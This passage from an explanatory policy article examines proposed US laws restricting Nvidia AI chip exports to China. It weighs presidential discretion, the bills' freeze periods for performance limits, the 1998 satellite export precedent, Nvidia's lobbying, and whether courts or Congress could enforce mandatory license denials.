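Supporters of the bills want to stop presidents from loosening chip controls after a private phone call or as part of a trade deal. Opponents say a president needs that freedom to negotiate, and that performance limits go out of date quickly when Nvidia releases a faster chip every year. Letting Commerce revise the limits after a set time partly answers the second objection, but the sponsors haven't explained why they chose 30, 24 or 18 months. Courts could also rarely stop an administration that stretched the law.

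### Who should decide?

The H200 approval is the best evidence for taking the decision away from the president. US officials told Mint that one call from Huang upended months of planning for tighter controls. The opinion article in The Business Times argued that the chip bills would replace this kind of dealmaking with a law that a future president could not bargain away.

Trump values the freedom to bargain. Mint reported that he has defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not being tougher on China, because he sees no sense in antagonizing Beijing during trade talks. David Sacks also worried about this in January, when he agreed that the AI OVERWATCH Act would handicap the president. A president who can offer China American chips may get something valuable in return, such as rare earth exports, if China wants the chips badly enough.

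But a fixed limit can also help a negotiator, who can say that he has no authority to offer the chips. That works only until the freeze on the limits ends, and Chinese officials could wait for that date. The objection is also weaker for Blackwells, since Trump says he doesn't want China to have them.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block a chip export license by joint resolution but not issue one, and Commerce could still refuse any sale. The activist Laura Loomer was therefore wrong to complain that the bill would hand control of chip exports to Congress. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) quotes her warning that if Democrats won the House, as they since have, Hakeem Jeffries "could greenlight sales of these chips to China." Mast dismissed this as Nvidia's lobbying talking points.

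Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a simpler objection in November. He said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" for older Nvidia chips, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Even if he is right, the administration could change those restrictions next month.

Elizabeth Warren told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the administration "had the tools to stop these chips" and asked why it hadn't used them, according to Hendrix's transcript. That is a good reason to make denial mandatory instead of giving Commerce more optional powers, but also a reason to doubt that the same officials would enforce the denial vigorously.

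### Would a law make policy more predictable?

Reversals like the one over the H20 chip in 2025 make it hard for companies to plan. They also leave allies such as the Netherlands and Japan with less reason to give up sales to China at Washington's request.

The bills would provide only half of the certainty that companies want, because Commerce could still tighten the limits at any time.

Huang's case for selling chips depends on a reliable supply, because he argues that Chinese companies will keep relying on American technology if they can buy it. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes the financier Louis-Vincent Gave, who compared this to a drug dealer hooking a customer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagreed in January, writing that China will develop its own chip industry whatever happens and that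 selling it chips gives it "a big boost" in the meantime. Huang and Amodei both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that would use them.

Chinese buyers are unlikely to become dependent on chips that a president can cut off overnight. Huang's strategy would work better under a law that guaranteed sales below a clear limit, but none of the bills does that.

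### The satellite precedent

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, makes the most detailed historical argument against the bills. In 1998 he voted for a defense bill that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Congress was reacting to reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free," after the initials of the weapons export rules.

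The comparison only partly fits the chip denials. The satellite rules made American parts a problem for buyers in friendly countries too, while the chip denials would apply to China and a few other countries. A French company buying B200s for its own use would have no new reason to look for another supplier. The satellite case is a better warning about the defense bill's other two measures, which would require tracking of exported chips and put pressure on allies.

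The former congressman also pointed to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But Commerce was approving H200 sales for much of that period, so the increase is weak evidence of what a mandatory denial would do.

The satellite case supports putting a time limit on the frozen definition. Congress took about 14 years to let the president move commercial satellites off the weapons list, which it did in the defense bill for fiscal 2013. Under the chip bills, Commerce could correct a bad limit without waiting for a new law.

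### Can Congress judge chips?

Representative Darrell Issa objected in January that Congress makes a poor regulator. His criticism is fair for the part of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would send individual H200 licenses to two committees. It applies less to the ban on Blackwell-class chips, because Congress would set the limits once and Commerce would apply them. Mast told the committee that he would have no business judging these sales if the chips were only for video games, but that they concerned "the future of military warfare," according to Roll Call.

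Nvidia and AMD objected in September that overly broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster and cost American companies the Chinese market, according to Asianet Newsable. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, "has been very opposed" to legislation tightening chip controls, Chris McGuire told CBS News in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. A former official of the group said Nvidia had overruled even statements that acknowledged national security concerns. The association's best-known technical complaint, that a requirement is "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," is about tracking chips under the Chip Security Act, not license denials.

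### How far has Nvidia softened?

In December 2025, Huang called lawmakers "wise" for leaving the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Some senators already distrusted him on chip sales to China. Louisiana Republican John Kennedy said he didn't consider Huang "an objective, credible source," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

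Nvidia softened its position on November 30, 2026, the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang. The company said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set "appropriate limits" on exports to countries of concern, including which chips could be exported and how many. It also supported legislation to authorize Commerce's new remote access rule, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* called the announcement a major policy shift for Huang.

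The shift was smaller than it sounded. In remarks prepared for the House interview, Huang accepted that the government should refuse some sales. But International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says US Government Never Warned Him* pointed out that the published excerpts didn't name any type of buyer he would exclude or any sale he would allow. In the interview, he said that selling Blackwells to China would benefit the United States, according to Ynet's *נחשף תמליל תשאול מנכ"ל אנבידיה*, an Israeli report on the transcript. Nvidia now accepts that Congress has a role in setting limits, but Huang still disagrees with the main limit in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

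### Why 30, 24 or 18 months?

In their main public statements, the sponsors don't explain any of these numbers. Senator Pete Ricketts's office explained at length why the United States should deny China advanced chips, but not why Commerce should have to wait 30 months before changing the definition. Gregory Meeks welcomed a ban that would keep Blackwells from China for at least two years, but didn't explain the two-year minimum.

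The periods in these bills look like the results of bargaining. A 2025 text of the GAIN AI Act, published by the Senate Banking Committee, would have made Commerce wait 36 months before adding new technical parameters to its definition of an advanced chip. The SAFE Chips Act cut the wait to 30 months. Mast's first AI OVERWATCH Act had 18 months, the April 2026 Senate version had 24, and senators went back to 18 in July. That reversal suggests the sponsors did not base the period on how fast chips age or how far behind China is.

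#### What Nvidia would be selling by then

Nvidia usually releases a new generation of data center chips one year and an upgraded version the next. Eastland reported that Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In March 2025 Huang presented a roadmap with Rubin Ultra due in the second half of 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, due in 2028.

The table assumes that Nvidia keeps to that schedule and that every period starts on December 18, 2026. For the AI OVERWATCH Act's period to start then, Commerce may have to send its AI strategy to Congress that day.

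| Period | Bill | End date | Nvidia's newest chip | Blackwell by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | AI OVERWATCH Act, July 2026 version | June 18, 2028 | Rubin Ultra | One generation old |
| 24 months | AI OVERWATCH Act, S. 4456; RESTRICT Act | December 18, 2028 | Feynman | Two generations old |
| 30 months | SAFE Chips Act | June 18, 2029 | Feynman | Two generations old |
| 36 months | GAIN AI Act | December 18, 2029 | Probably an upgraded Feynman | Two generations old |

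The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so it would be three generations old when the SAFE Chips Act's 30 months ended.

#### Is the period too long?

Under a freeze of 24 months or more, Commerce would still have to deny China chips that were two generations old. Huang argued that China wouldn't accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer it "the most competitive chips we can," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). On this view, a fixed limit will eventually leave American companies with nothing to sell that Chinese customers want, because the rest of the market will keep advancing.

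But a Blackwell chip that is old by American standards could still be far better than anything China can make. Even if Huawei matched the H200's TPP in late 2027, the TPP of the B200, a Blackwell chip, would be about 2.3 times as high (36,000 against 15,832).

The criticism is much stronger for one clause of the AI OVERWATCH Act. A data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, falls under the ban at a TPP of only 4,800. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

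TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

In June 2028, Commerce might therefore have to deny a license for a cheap new card no faster than an eight-year-old chip, even though it could license the H200, which has more than three times the computing power. The sponsors could have kept the clause and let its limit rise a little each year.

#### Is it too short?

Supporters of tighter controls can object that Commerce would regain its discretion over licenses while China was still far behind. FDD Action cites McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in January 2026 and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, selling the newest chips to China would give up a larger lead in 2028 than it would now.

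Either length in the AI OVERWATCH Act is probably long enough for Blackwells. They began shipping in late 2024, so if they follow the Institute for Progress's four-year pattern, they should remain useful for training leading models until about the end of 2028. An 18-month freeze would cover most of the time until then, and a 24-month freeze would cover nearly all of it.

The newer chips are the bigger problem. Rubin went on sale in 2026, so it should be useful for training leading models until about 2030. When the freeze ended, Commerce could raise the limits far enough to license Rubin as well as Blackwell. The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced in the Senate would require Commerce to find that the change would not harm national security, but an administration that wanted the sales would probably make that finding. If the 18 months apply to the denial itself, Commerce could license Rubin afterwards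 without changing the definition.

Congress could address both criticisms by letting the limits rise each year while keeping them a set distance below Nvidia's newest chips. It could also tie the limits to the best chip that China produces in large numbers, but then someone, probably Commerce, would have to measure that chip's performance, and the sponsors are trying to reduce Commerce's discretion.

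### Could a court make Commerce obey?

A court might step in if Commerce licensed a chip plainly over the limit, but would be much less likely to if Commerce stretched an unclear definition.

People usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). But ECRA exempts everything Commerce does under ECRA's main part from the APA's main rules on making regulations and on court review (section 4821(a), U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). The SAFE Chips Act would put the duty to deny licenses in the same part (U.S. Congress, bill text), so the exemption would cover that duty too. The AI OVERWATCH Act would also amend ECRA and would probably have the same result.

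In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called an earlier version of this exemption unnecessary and recommended repealing it. Congress put the exemption in ECRA anyway in 2018.

#### What kind of lawsuit is left

A challenger can still argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., explained how hard that argument is to make in a case about a Chinese textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce had put the company on the Entity List over forced labor. The company argued that ECRA allowed listings for threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses.

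The company lost in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Judge Katsas wrote that a challenger must show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" command, not just that it misread the law. He quoted an earlier decision that said such claims rarely succeed. ECRA doesn't forbid listing companies for human rights abuses, and it lets the Secretary take other actions needed to carry out the act. The court also gives the executive branch extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

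A license for a B200 would be easier to challenge. The chip's TPP is far above 21,000, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would clearly require Commerce to deny the license. Katsas also reasoned that Congress presumably wants courts to stop agencies from ignoring specific limits.

Where the bills are unclear, a judge who disagreed with Commerce's reading might have no power to overrule it. Commerce could, for example, license the H20 under the SAFE Chips Act by leaving the chip's PCIe connection out of the bandwidth total, or decide that a slightly modified H200 wasn't a new chip. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, but it based that decision on section 706 of the APA, which ECRA's exemption covers. An administration that wanted to allow more chip sales would therefore be much safer stretching a definition than defying the ban outright.

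The federal appeals court for the western states has gone further. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), 22 states and the District of Columbia challenged the transfer of 3D-printed gun files from the State Department's weapons list to Commerce's control list. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that ECRA had made Commerce's decisions "in effect, judicially unreviewable." He reasoned that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, which it normally gives through the APA. Judge Robert Whaley dissented, objecting that the decision let the new system escape proper oversight. Anyone challenging a chip license would probably sue in Washington, D.C., to avoid this precedent.

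#### Who could sue

A challenger also has to show that the license caused it concrete harm. The exporter and the Chinese buyer would both want the license, so neither would sue. An American company could try to sue if the sale had delayed its own order, as could a rival chipmaker that Commerce had refused a license. But they would first have to find out about the license, and Mast released Commerce's chip approvals in November 2026, six months after the last of them. Individual members of Congress generally can't sue, because the Supreme Court held in 1997 that a loss of legislative power was too abstract an injury.

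Nvidia could sue if Commerce wrongly *refused* a license, since it would lose the sale. But it would face the same demanding test, and would have little chance of winning a dispute over how to read an unclear definition.

### What if the administration ignored the law?

Trump set a recent precedent by repeatedly postponing enforcement of a law that would have banned TikTok in 2025, even though the Supreme Court had upheld it. His Justice Department assured technology companies that they wouldn't face penalties for continuing to work with the app.

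A chip denial would be harder to ignore, because it works even if officials do nothing. An exporter can't lawfully ship without a license, so to get around the denial, an official would have to sign a license that the law prohibited. If the exporter relied on that license, a later administration could revoke it and investigate the sale. Nvidia might well refuse to take that risk, since it stopped shipping H200s in November even though it had licenses for them.

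An article in The Business Times predicts quieter resistance. Both parties consider the export agency short of experts, according to the article, and laws that an administration carries out reluctantly "tend to bend." Officials could read exemptions generously or put little effort into checking what a chip can do.

Congress would have some warning of a formal change. ECRA requires the president to notify the Senate Banking Committee before amending the export regulations, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*. But classifying one company's chip might not involve an amendment, so the committee might learn of the decision only after the chips had shipped.

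If Commerce issued a prohibited license anyway, Congress could hold hearings, subpoena the records or delay the president's nominees. It could also forbid Commerce from spending money on licenses for particular chips. The president would have to sign that restriction, but Congress could put it in a spending bill that he would find hard to veto.

Congress could probably also cancel a new Commerce rule under the Congressional Review Act, which makes it easier to pass a resolution in the Senate. ECRA's exemption doesn't cover that act. But the president could veto the resolution, and Congress couldn't use the procedure against a single license.
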